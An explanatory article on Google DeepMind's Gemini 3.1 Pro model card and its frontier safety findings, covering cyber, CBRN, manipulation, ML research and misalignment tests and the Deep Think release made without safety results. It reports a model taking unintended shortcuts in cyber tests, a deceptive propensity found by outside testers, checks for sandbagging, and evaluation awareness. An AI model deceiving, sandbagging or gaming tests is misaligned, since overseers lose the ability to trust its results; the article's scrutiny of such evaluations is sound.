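# The Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card and Its Frontier Safety Results, February 2026

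## Google's safety framework and the Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025

Google DeepMind published the nine-page *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) alongside the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. Its last section gives the model's results on the company's tests for severe risks. The most notable result was in cybersecurity, where the model reached the company's alert threshold but not the higher "critical" level. The card also drew attention because a week earlier Google had upgraded Deep Think, a Gemini mode that uses much more computation on each answer, and had published no safety results with the upgrade.

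Gemini 3.1 Pro has no separate safety report. Its model card gives the results in a table and refers readers to the November 2025 report on the preceding model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details. To understand how Google reached the February findings, readers need to start with that report and the rules that both documents apply.

### The framework

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe the model, how the developer tested it and its known limits. The severe-risk section of Google's cards is a summary. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), that section is one page long, with one table row per type of risk, and a separate 25-page report gives the reasoning.

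Google DeepMind sets out its rules in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, was current when the model card appeared. The framework centres on critical capability levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless someone adds protections. To define a CCL, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to a particular harm, then determines the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Version 3.0 covers five domains.

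| Domain | Critical capability level | Roughly what the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Uplift Level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2 |
| Cyber | Uplift Level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Level 1 | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on the same scale | 2 |
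| Machine learning R&D | Acceleration Level 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 |
| Machine learning R&D | Automation Level 1 | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | Understand its situation and evade oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a loss of human control | None |

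"Uplift" means help beyond what people could manage without generative AI. The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND and concern the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The framework does not define "severe scale" numerically. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented harmful manipulation as a new domain and explained that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling.

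Google can still release a model that has reached a CCL. In the misuse domains (CBRN, cyber and manipulation), it must first write a safety case, an argument that protections have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and an internal governance body must accept it. The safety case may take into account what competitors already offer. Google DeepMind reasons that if an equally capable model is publicly available with few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. A model below every CCL needs no safety case, because the company deems its level of severe risk acceptable. Much therefore depends on the finding "CCL not reached", and the company concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

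### The safety buffer

The alert threshold is meant to keep a model from reaching a CCL unnoticed between two rounds of testing. It is a result on Google's "early warning" tests that falls short of the CCL, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the previous generation of models, places the thresholds "significantly below the actual CCLs".

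The logic of the alert threshold can be written as arithmetic, though Google does not write it this way. If capability could be measured on a single scale, C would be the critical level and g the most that models could plausibly gain between one round of tests and the next. Google then sets the alert threshold A at C − g or lower. A model that scores below A is more than g short of C, so no successor built before the next round should reach C, and Google need not check each successor against C.

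That assumption doesn't hold for a model at or above A. The model may itself be well short of C, but its successor could reach C, and the only way to find out is to test the successor against the CCL directly. The same is true of later models, because the buffer no longer offers any assurance in a domain once its alert threshold has been reached.

How large g can be depends on an empirical assumption, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues call approximate continuity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines this as the assumption that capability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as computation and research effort grow continuously. The paper cites studies in which extra computation at the moment of answering, the kind Deep Think uses, also brought smooth gains. A sharp rise in either computation or research effort could use up the buffer between two tests. The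 framework lets Google test more often, or move the threshold, if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

Google DeepMind seems to have grown more confident in its safety buffer. *Gemini 2.5* states that if a model does not reach the threshold, it is "unlikely" that models will reach the CCL before the next regular test, whereas the February 2026 card states that "we can assume" they will not. These documents also do not give the cyber threshold as a score, so outsiders cannot check how wide the buffer is.

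When a model reaches a threshold, the framework calls for a response plan. Staff assess how close the model is to the CCL, consulting outside experts if needed, and decide on further tests or protections.

### Costing a cyberattack

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats cyber risk as a matter of cost. Staff took more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases. They went through every case with one or two specialists, who estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and then estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. Together the two estimates give a rough saving. If one phase made up 40 per cent of an attack's cost and AI could do half of it, the attack would become a fifth cheaper, leaving aside what the AI costs to run. (Those numbers are invented. The report prints none.)

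The approach builds on Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argued that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is that it could make attack stages that used to demand rare expertise or months of work far easier and faster, because those stages have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. They proposed tracking a "basket" of typical attacks over time, much as statisticians track consumer prices.

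Google uses a "key skills" benchmark to measure how much of this a model can do. Its challenges are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI agent has to find hidden data in a simulated computer system. The first version has 50 challenges from an outside firm, Pattern Labs, which keeps them unpublished so that they are unlikely to appear in models' training data. Twelve are "hard", meaning at the level of an experienced professional, and each isolates one bottleneck task.

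An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the hard challenges when Rodriguez and colleagues tested it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six in mid-2025, which set off the cyber alert for the first time. *Gemini 2.5* says that revisions within a few months could reach the CCL, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections. At the time, a model reached the cyber CCL if its help cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Version 3 of the framework replaced the tenfold figure with the looser test of added expected harm.

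Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, solved four challenges. This was fewer than the previous model, but according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company had since made a few challenges more realistic, and so harder. The model still met the alert threshold.

### What Gemini 3 Pro could do

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and described the model's safety evaluations as the most comprehensive of any Google model to date (Fortune, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. On two of them, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's specialists read the transcripts and counted both as solved, because they judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them anyway.

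Because the benchmark was nearly exhausted, Google DeepMind turned to a second version it had commissioned for this situation. Its 13 challenges simulate whole attacks, each requiring the agent to complete several stages in a row. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them end to end. Google DeepMind calls these results preliminary and takes them as confirmation that the model had met the alert threshold but not reached the CCL. No score triggers that determination automatically; cybersecurity experts made it after reviewing the results.

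A challenge counts as solved if one attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. A model that succeeds once in 50 independent tries on average has a 78 per cent chance of at least one success in 75 attempts, against 18 per cent in ten. The score of 11 out of 12 therefore shows the model's best performance but is weak evidence of its reliability, while zero out of 13 is fairly strong evidence that the model cannot fully complete those challenges. Comparisons with older models are less exact because the test conditions differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts, but Gemini 3 Pro had extra tools, including web search, and a higher limit on the number of steps. Google warns against a strict comparison.

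The report's argument is weakest where it infers that the model does not give enough uplift because it cannot complete an attack alone. The CCL concerns help to human attackers, who can do for themselves whatever the model cannot. Google had made the same point about an older set of tests, which it thought could not rule out the uplift CCL because people might still work faster on phases the tests did not cover. Gemini 3 Pro had also come close to a perfect score on single bottleneck tasks, where a human would most want help. The cost model should support this inference by turning the model's skills into savings for attackers and those savings into expected harm, but the report gives neither the estimated saving nor the saving that would count as too much. The conclusion may well be right, but readers have to take this step on trust.

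Google ran automated checks in every domain for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance to avoid looking dangerous, and found none. Staff also read transcripts from the machine learning and misalignment tests by hand and found cases in which the model showed awareness that it was in an artificial environment.

The company released Gemini 3 Pro with fine-tuning against harmful answers and filters on what users type. The model is supposed to refuse concrete help with an attack but allow textbook material, research and defensive work. Measures against theft of the weights include access controls and threat detection. Google DeepMind assesses that the cyber protections "substantially reduce the risk posed", but gives no measurement. Because it had found that the model reached no CCL, its rules did not require a safety case.

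### The CBRN alert that went away

The cyber alert remained in place under version 3 of the framework, but the CBRN alert did not. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, eight internal and seven external experts probed it on specific scenarios and estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches for some steps toward an attack. Google DeepMind declared that the model had reached the alert threshold and could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. It released the model anyway, with usage monitoring, account bans and an internal safety case.

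By November, Google had concluded that Deep Think had been below the CCL after all, and Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was, if anything, more knowledgeable than Deep Think, and did notably better on one set of biology questions. Google had meanwhile changed the CCL's definition from a substantial increase in a low-resourced actor's "ability to cause a mass casualty event" to added expected harm in reference scenarios. Google DeepMind describes the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. It also had new evidence, including preliminary results, which it does not report, from an outside randomised trial of whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. The published material does not make clear how much of the change came from the new evidence and how much from the new definition. Google kept its CBRN protections in place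 as a precaution.

### Outside testers and an outside critic

Independent groups also tested the model using their own methods. Cyber testers found it faster than human baselines on certain well-defined tasks but weaker on hard ones. Chemistry and biology testers found that it saved trained users time but gave untrained users little help and sometimes hindered them. A radiological and nuclear assessment rated its misuse potential "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Tests for extremism and harms to democracy used about 75,000 prompts. Other tests covered deception and sabotage of AI research. They found a "substantial propensity" for deception in limited circumstances, but Google's specialists thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was poor at stealth.

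The report does not name the outside groups, but in December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. The groups in the report tested what it calls a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google relied on its own benchmarks to conclude that the released version was not materially more capable. Google ran its 12 hard cyber challenges on the final version, so the difference in versions weakens the outside corroboration more than the cyber finding.

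In *Gemini 3*, a review of the launch documents, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the report repeatedly "hides the football", withholding key information or making it hard to understand. He did not think that Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem, and he accepted the machine learning result. But he believed that the model probably gave substantial cyber uplift and that Google was playing it down. He objected that Google had responded to a near-perfect score on the old test by citing a new test that it did not show. He also found the two shortcuts more troubling than Google did, because a model had in effect hacked a test of its hacking ability.

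The report answers part of this criticism. Google disclosed the shortcuts and counted them towards the model's score, which makes the assessment more cautious. Its experts judged it likely, from transcripts, that the model could win without the shortcuts, and Mowshowitz gave the company too much credit in thinking it had confirmed this. The report also describes how the new cyber challenges differ from the old, and Google DeepMind hoped to publish more about them. Keeping the challenges secret is easy to justify, but it is harder to see why the company could not publish how many stages of each attack the model completed, which would bear directly on uplift.

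Mowshowitz's other complaints mostly stand. On manipulation, Google gives the number of participants and the odds ratios but not the underlying success rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the model changed many minds or few. On CBRN, he suspected that Google was relying on its models to lack hands-on laboratory knowledge and to gain it gradually enough for the tests to detect, which is the continuity assumption again. Google also reports that internal and external red teams continually try to break its protections, which matter more once a model is past the alert threshold, but it gives no figure for how often they succeed.

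## The Deep Think update of 12 February 2026 and the missing safety results

On 12 February 2026, Google released a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's top consumer plan, got it in the Gemini app that day. Google also let selected researchers, engineers and companies use Deep Think through its programming interface (API) for the first time. In the launch post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026), Google presented the mode as a tool for working scientists. Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, had used it to review a technical paper, and it found a logical flaw that human peer reviewers had missed. A laboratory at Duke University had used it to design a recipe for growing thin films of possible semiconductor materials.

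Google published no safety results with the upgrade, and the launch post did not name the model underneath.

### How large the jump was

The biggest gain was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that tests whether a model can work out logical patterns it has never seen. The earlier Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1 per cent, and the updated version scored 84.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists in many academic fields, the score rose from 41.0 to 48.4 per cent without tools.

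Deep Think also scored 3,455 on Codeforces, a competitive programming test that uses the Elo rating system from chess. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2,512. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with that lead should win more than 99 per cent of contests. On MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images as well as text, Deep Think scored 81.5 per cent against 81.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder took this to mean that the upgrade had mostly improved abstract reasoning.

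None of these tests measures whether a model can help with an attack. But Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyber, and a large gain in programming is at least a reason to rerun the cyber tests.

### Calvin's question and Google's reply

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card (another name for a model card, usually a longer one). He wrote that, given the jump in capabilities, it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He thought it appropriate for critics to scrutinize the risks a company discloses. His larger complaint was that if companies escape scrutiny when they disclose nothing, silence becomes the safest choice for their reputations.

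Most objections to the Gemini 3 Pro report drew on details that Google had chosen to publish, which lends this some support. The Deep Think update included no odds ratios or challenge scores to criticize. Google still had to respond when Calvin noticed the omission, but that depended on someone outside the company looking for a missing document.

Zvi Mowshowitz relays Google's response in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026). After correcting its first statement, Google said that the upgrade's greater capability did not trigger any requirement under the Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz paraphrases this and does not explain what was wrong with the first statement, so Google's exact wording is uncertain. He welcomed the tests but found both the delay and the claim that they were optional "unacceptable".

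Google had given a similar answer a year earlier. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). The first safety report came almost a month after the public got access, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments made at an international summit in 2024, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google and other companies had promised there to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks.

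### Did the framework require new tests?

The framework asks little of Google when it comes to publication. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with government authorities. It may also inform other organisations. Nowhere in version 3.0 does Google DeepMind commit itself to publishing test results on the day it releases a model. The missing card therefore did not in itself breach the framework. (California's law is a separate matter.)

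The requirement to test is stricter. Google assesses a new frontier model for severe risks when it first releases the model outside the company. The Gemini 3 Pro report states that Google DeepMind assesses later versions again if the model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to the framework, this is because the earlier argument that the risks are acceptable may no longer hold after a material change. To detect such changes, staff run a broad set of capability tests, including automated benchmarks for coding and reasoning, and use the results to decide whether the model also needs the early warning tests.

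The February update very likely met that bar. The ARC-AGI-2 score had nearly doubled, a result Google called "unprecedented", and the programming rating was far above Gemini 3 Pro's. These are public benchmarks, and Google may rely more on internal ones, but its list of things to check includes both reasoning and coding.

Google has some defences. The framework does not define "material" numerically, so the company can use its judgement. It also allows Google to skip steps where a previous assessment is still appropriate, and a model can get much better at abstract puzzles without becoming more useful to someone planning an attack. Google could also argue that the rule does not cover Deep Think because it is a way of running a model, not a version of one.

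That last defence fits poorly with Google's own practice. In August 2025, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think its own model card and tested it for severe risks. That version had also received extra reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, so it differed from the ordinary model in more than the time it spent on each answer. It set off a CBRN alert that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not, which had already shown that switching to Deep Think could change a safety finding.

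The claim that no new tests were required looks weakest for cyber. Gemini 3 Pro had already used up the safety buffer in that domain. The November finding that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the cyber CCL is little evidence that an untested system with much better programming scores would also fall short.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, explains more clearly when and how the company reassesses new model versions, according to the newsletter review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

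### Brown's defence

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. Mowshowitz quotes his argument at length. It starts from the fact that a model's ability now depends heavily on inference compute, the computation it spends on answering. On the hardest tests, the same OpenAI model performs very differently at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Most companies wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute made so much difference, so the frameworks treat capability as a fixed property of each model.

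Brown also pointed out that outsiders can spend more on inference without Deep Think by building a scaffold, which is software that runs a model many times and checks or combines its answers. In his view, anyone prepared to pay for enough computation could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. He proposed testing each model at high spending from the start, for example by asking what it could do with a very good scaffold and $1,000 of inference. If companies did that, releasing Deep Think would probably add little risk beyond that of Gemini 3 Pro, except that it would give casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

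Later evidence supports Brown's premise. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results in March 2026 suggesting that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. It then tried large compute budgets in other fields, including software engineering and mathematics, and again found that tests with a fixed budget can mislead. Brown developed the idea in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, and proposed that evaluators publish graphs of performance against compute instead of single scores.

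But the premise gives Google only limited support, because Brown's conclusion holds only if someone has tested the base model at high spending. Google partly meets this condition. In its framework, it says it seeks to test models with appropriate scaffolding to cover the systems people are likely to build. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each cyber challenge, which is one way of spending more. However, the framework sets no spending level, and repeated separate attempts are not the same as a system that Google has designed to turn extra computation into better answers.

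Mowshowitz replied that somebody should have had test results whether or not Google's scaffold was appreciably better than what outsiders could already build. If it was no better, he argued, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with that kind of scaffold at its release, and other companies should have tested their models the same way. If it was appreciably better, it needed its own tests.

Mowshowitz also doubted that a packaged product adds as little as Brown suggested. Much of the effort in using extra inference goes into working out how to use it well. Once a company has done that work and put the result behind a button, any user, including a malicious one, can spend $1,000 on computation and benefit from it without any engineering effort. He thinks this matters because present-day safety relies on many imperfect barriers, and difficulty of use is one of them.

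Both men argued on the assumption that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but the scores already gave some reason to doubt it. Mowshowitz had reported in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* that the earlier Deep Think preview spent about 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 to raise the score from 31.1 to 45.1 per cent. At that rate, about seven points for each tenfold increase in spending, going from 45.1 to 84.6 per cent would require spending several hundred thousand times more. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and a better scaffold could improve on that rate, but more computation alone was unlikely to explain the gain.

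### What the launch of Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed

A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch post, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), opens with the Deep Think update and then calls the new model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". This probably means that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, or on something very close to it.

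If so, the argument about scaffolds has little bearing on this release, because Google had given paying customers a new model, not just a way to get more out of one it had already tested and documented. The first external release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, in at least one mode, would then have been on 12 February, a week before Google published its model card. Under the framework, Google would have had to assess it either as a new frontier model or as a later version with a material increase in performance. Brown's advice about high-compute testing would still be sound, but Google could not have learned what a different model would do in February by testing Gemini 3 Pro more thoroughly in November.

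The ARC-AGI-2 scores fit this reading.

| Model | Ordinary mode | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (for Deep Think, the February update) | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent without Deep Think, at 96 cents per puzzle. That is far above the old Deep Think's score, so most of the jump that surprised people on 12 February could have come from a better model. Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion, though he noted that Google published different sets of benchmarks for the two releases, which makes them harder to compare on other tests.

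None of this is confirmation. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on new models, quoted Google's sentence on launch day in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) and wrote that it "sounds like" the Deep Think release had been the public's first exposure to the 3.1 family. Mowshowitz wrote more firmly that the update "turns out to be a runtime configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro", meaning the same model with different settings, but he cited no source. In the trade press, Swagath (2026) read Google's wording the other way round, describing Deep Think in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* as the technical foundation for the new model.

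Swagath's version is harder to reconcile with Google's statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro makes the Deep Think results possible. It isn't absurd, though, since companies do use slower, stronger systems to help train faster ones. In the model card, Google DeepMind treats Deep Think as a mode of Gemini 3.1 Pro and reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", which favours the usual reading. However, the card does not mention the 12 February release.

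The update therefore very likely ran on some version of Gemini 3.1, but it is much less certain that this was the version Google released a week later. Google could have used an earlier version, or given Deep Think extra training of its own, as it had in 2025. The card's Deep Think results look like the safety tests Google had promised, but Google does not say that they are. Google also does not date the tests, so readers cannot tell from the card whether it finished them before subscribers started using the upgrade.

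## The model card of 19 February 2026 and what it found

Much of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Pro card. Ten entries do this: architecture, training data, data processing, hardware, software, known limitations, acceptable use, the approach to safety evaluation, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. Where Google DeepMind gives a reason, it says the new model "is based on Gemini 3 Pro".

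The model card's references lead to Google DeepMind's November 2025 description of Gemini 3 Pro. That model is a sparse mixture of experts, which reduces running costs by using only some of its parameters for each piece of input. Google trained it on its own chips, with data that included public web pages, code, images, audio, video, licensed collections, user data and synthetic data. Its knowledge ends in January 2025, and it sometimes makes things up. Google's usage policy prohibits uses including illegal activity, attacks on other people's systems and misinformation. The main risks Google names are jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and possible degradation over long conversations.

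Most of this presumably holds for Gemini 3.1 Pro too. But "based on" could mean anything from light to very heavy extra training, and Google does not explain what it changed to improve reasoning so much. The references are least useful on jailbreaks. In November, Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro resisted jailbreaks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but this does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro resists them better than Gemini 3 Pro.

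The new material is benchmark scores, a short table of ordinary safety tests and the severe-risk results. The most striking gain was on ARC-AGI-2, but Google also reports a rise from 59.2 to 85.9 per cent on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, and from 56.9 to 68.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests programming at the command line.

### Ordinary safety tests

Google's automated content tests check whether a model follows the company's rules on topics such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous advice. The card reports the results only as percentage-point changes from Gemini 3 Pro.

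| Test | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +0.10 | Slightly worse |
| Safety in multiple languages | +0.11 | Slightly worse |
| Safety of answers about images | −0.33 | Slightly better |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02 | Slightly better |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08 | Slightly better |

The signs in the February card's table are easy to misread because Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but explains in words which direction is better only for tone. The July 2026 card for a smaller model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), labels each row of the same table. Lower is better for the three safety tests and for unjustified refusals, and higher is better for tone.

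Google says Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" its predecessor on safety. Two of the three safety scores got worse, though a simple average of the three improved by 0.04 points. Google does not say how many prompts it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether changes this small are more than noise. Text safety had improved by 10.4 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz called the new numbers a wash, which seems right. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all the losses were false alarms or minor. Its human red teams found the two models about equally safe, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met the company's launch requirements for child safety.

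### Cyberattack capability

Google ran a full new round of severe-risk tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of relying on the November findings. For every domain except cyber, the results table covers only Deep Think mode. This is cautious if Deep Think is the model at its strongest, but it makes the results harder to compare with Gemini 3 Pro's, because a difference could come from the new model or from the extra computation.

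The cyber result matters most. The safety buffer was already used up, so Google had to test the new model against the CCL itself. Although the card gives no cyber score, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is more capable in cyber than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold, but does not provide the uplift required for the CCL.

In November, the same row of the table held two scores: 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, and none of 13 simulated attacks completed from end to end. Only one hard challenge was left to solve, so that set had little room to show an improvement. The "increase" Google mentions could mean that the model succeeded in more of its attempts, got further through the simulated attacks, or did better on tests Google has not described. Google does not report in the card how many of the 13 attacks Gemini 3.1 Pro completed. The November argument still holds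 if the number is zero, but if it is two or three, that argument fails and Google must have had another.

Google reports that, once inference costs were taken into account, the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it. This can happen even if Deep Think is more likely to succeed on any single attempt. In an invented example, an ordinary attempt at a challenge costs $1 and succeeds 3 per cent of the time, while a Deep Think attempt costs $20 and succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With $100, an attacker could buy 100 ordinary attempts, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, or five Deep Think attempts, with a 56 per cent chance.

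That result would not rule out an advantage for attackers with plenty of money. But Google also found that even at high levels of inference, the Deep Think results did "not suggest higher capability" than the ordinary mode. So Deep Think did not seem to solve challenges that the ordinary model could not solve at all. This is close to the high-spending test that Noam Brown had called for when critics attacked the Deep Think release. However, Google does not say how much it spent, so readers can't judge what "high" means.

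The finding is reassuring about Deep Think, with some caveats. If Google used capture-the-flag challenges again, they favour repeated cheap attempts, because a failed attempt uses only computation. In a real intrusion, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so an attacker might pay more for a mode that fails less often. Google also compared two modes of the same model. If the Deep Think upgrade of 12 February ran on Gemini 3.1, as seems likely, its users moved from a Gemini 3 Pro system to one built on a model with stronger cyber skills. Those users could have gained capabilities that day even if Deep Think adds nothing to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

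### Weapons knowledge and manipulation

The outcome for CBRN risks was the same as in November, but Google described the model's information differently. In November, it called Gemini 3 Pro's information "accurate and occasionally actionable". In February, it called Gemini 3.1 Pro's "highly accurate and actionable". Google still found that the model does not offer instructions new or complete enough to significantly help a threat actor with low to medium resources, and placed it below the alert threshold.

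Google also qualified its finding by saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro fails to give sufficiently detailed instructions "for critical stages", whereas Gemini 3 Pro "generally" failed to give them. Read literally, this leaves open the possibility that the newer model gives complete instructions for less critical stages. The wording of a summary is limited evidence, and some of the change may come from testing in Deep Think mode. Still, the answers evidently improved, and Google's finding now depends more on what the model gets wrong or leaves out at the hardest steps.

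Actionable answers may still provide little uplift, as the November results for Gemini 3 Pro show. Google DeepMind reported that experts who probed the model on nuclear scenarios found its answers generally accurate and actionable, but judged the uplift minimal because the answers contained little that was not already on the web. In the other three fields, the main benefit was time saved in gathering public information. Gemini 3 Pro also showed no significant improvement on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The February card reports better answers but does not specify which of the four fields improved or by how much.

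Google tests for manipulation by running experiments on people. The November study had 610 participants in Britain. Some discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative techniques, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how much their opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate money or sign a petition.

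The highest odds ratio for belief change with Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If 20 per cent of the people who read flashcards changed their minds, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, or a probability of about 47 per cent, with the chatbot. If only 2 per cent of the flashcard readers changed their minds, the same ratio gives about 7 per cent with the chatbot. Like the November report, the card omits the baseline needed to tell these two cases apart.

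The 3.6 figure is also a maximum, so the model did no better than that on any belief measure. Google gives no result for behaviour, although the manipulation CCL requires a model to change both beliefs and behaviour. Google does not revisit a November finding that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not measurably more effective. It said at the time that it would keep monitoring this.

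### Machine learning research and misalignment

The clearest numerical gain is in machine learning research. Google measures this with RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that Wijk and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each task takes a skilled person several hours. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro, it left out two tasks that need internet access, gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others, and in most cases counted the best attempt. A score of 1 matches a solution written by a human expert. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27.

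In one task, Optimise LLM Foundry, the model has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The original script took 300 seconds, the human reference solution took 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's version took 47. Google describes this as "double the human-normalised baseline score", but the times support "double" only as a statement about speed, since 47 seconds is half of 94. On a scale where 300 seconds counts as 0 and 94 seconds as 1, the model would score 253/206, or about 1.23. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal credit for each halving of the runtime, it would score about 1.6. The result is considerable on any of these measures, since the model made the script more than six times faster, compared with about three times for the human.

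According to Google, the average across all tasks, 1.27, was still below the alert threshold. This lower bound is the closest the card comes to giving a value for any threshold. In November, Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's score as "substantially below" the threshold, but in February it described the new score only as "beneath" it. If the threshold didn't change, the gap narrowed by 0.23 points, but the card doesn't show how much of it remained.

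The benchmark was also becoming less useful for ruling out danger. Google argued in November that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This is a good argument when the score is low, but an average above the human reference solution is hard to call low. A high score doesn't prove that a model would speed up progress much, because it can excel at short tasks with a clear measure of success and still be unable to run a research programme, let alone replace a whole team as the automation CCL requires. But Google would need other evidence to show how far the model is from being able to do that, and the card contains none.

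In the misalignment evaluations, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other situational awareness tests were uneven, and its ability to avoid detection was about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, so Google placed it below the alert threshold for misalignment.

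### What a reader can check

Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. That report explains the methods well but covers a different model, so it does not include the missing cyber scores or the reasons experts judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the CCL. Neither the report nor the card gives values for the alert thresholds.

Unlike the November report, the card does not describe any outside testing, though outsiders may have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also gives no result for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which Google had checked for in November. That check seems more important for a model that understands its situation better.

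Mowshowitz thought the summary was "way better than nothing" but "rather unacceptable", and that it set "a very poor precedent" for a model that was a true candidate for the frontier. In an independent index that combines many benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro third of the 161 models it was tracking at release, which supports calling it a frontier candidate. Mowshowitz wrongly wrote that the model had reached several alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached. The card names only one, for cyber, and Google places the model below the thresholds in the other four domains. He was also too harsh in saying that Google gave no details of the gains in machine learning research, since the card includes the RE-Bench averages and the LLM Foundry times.

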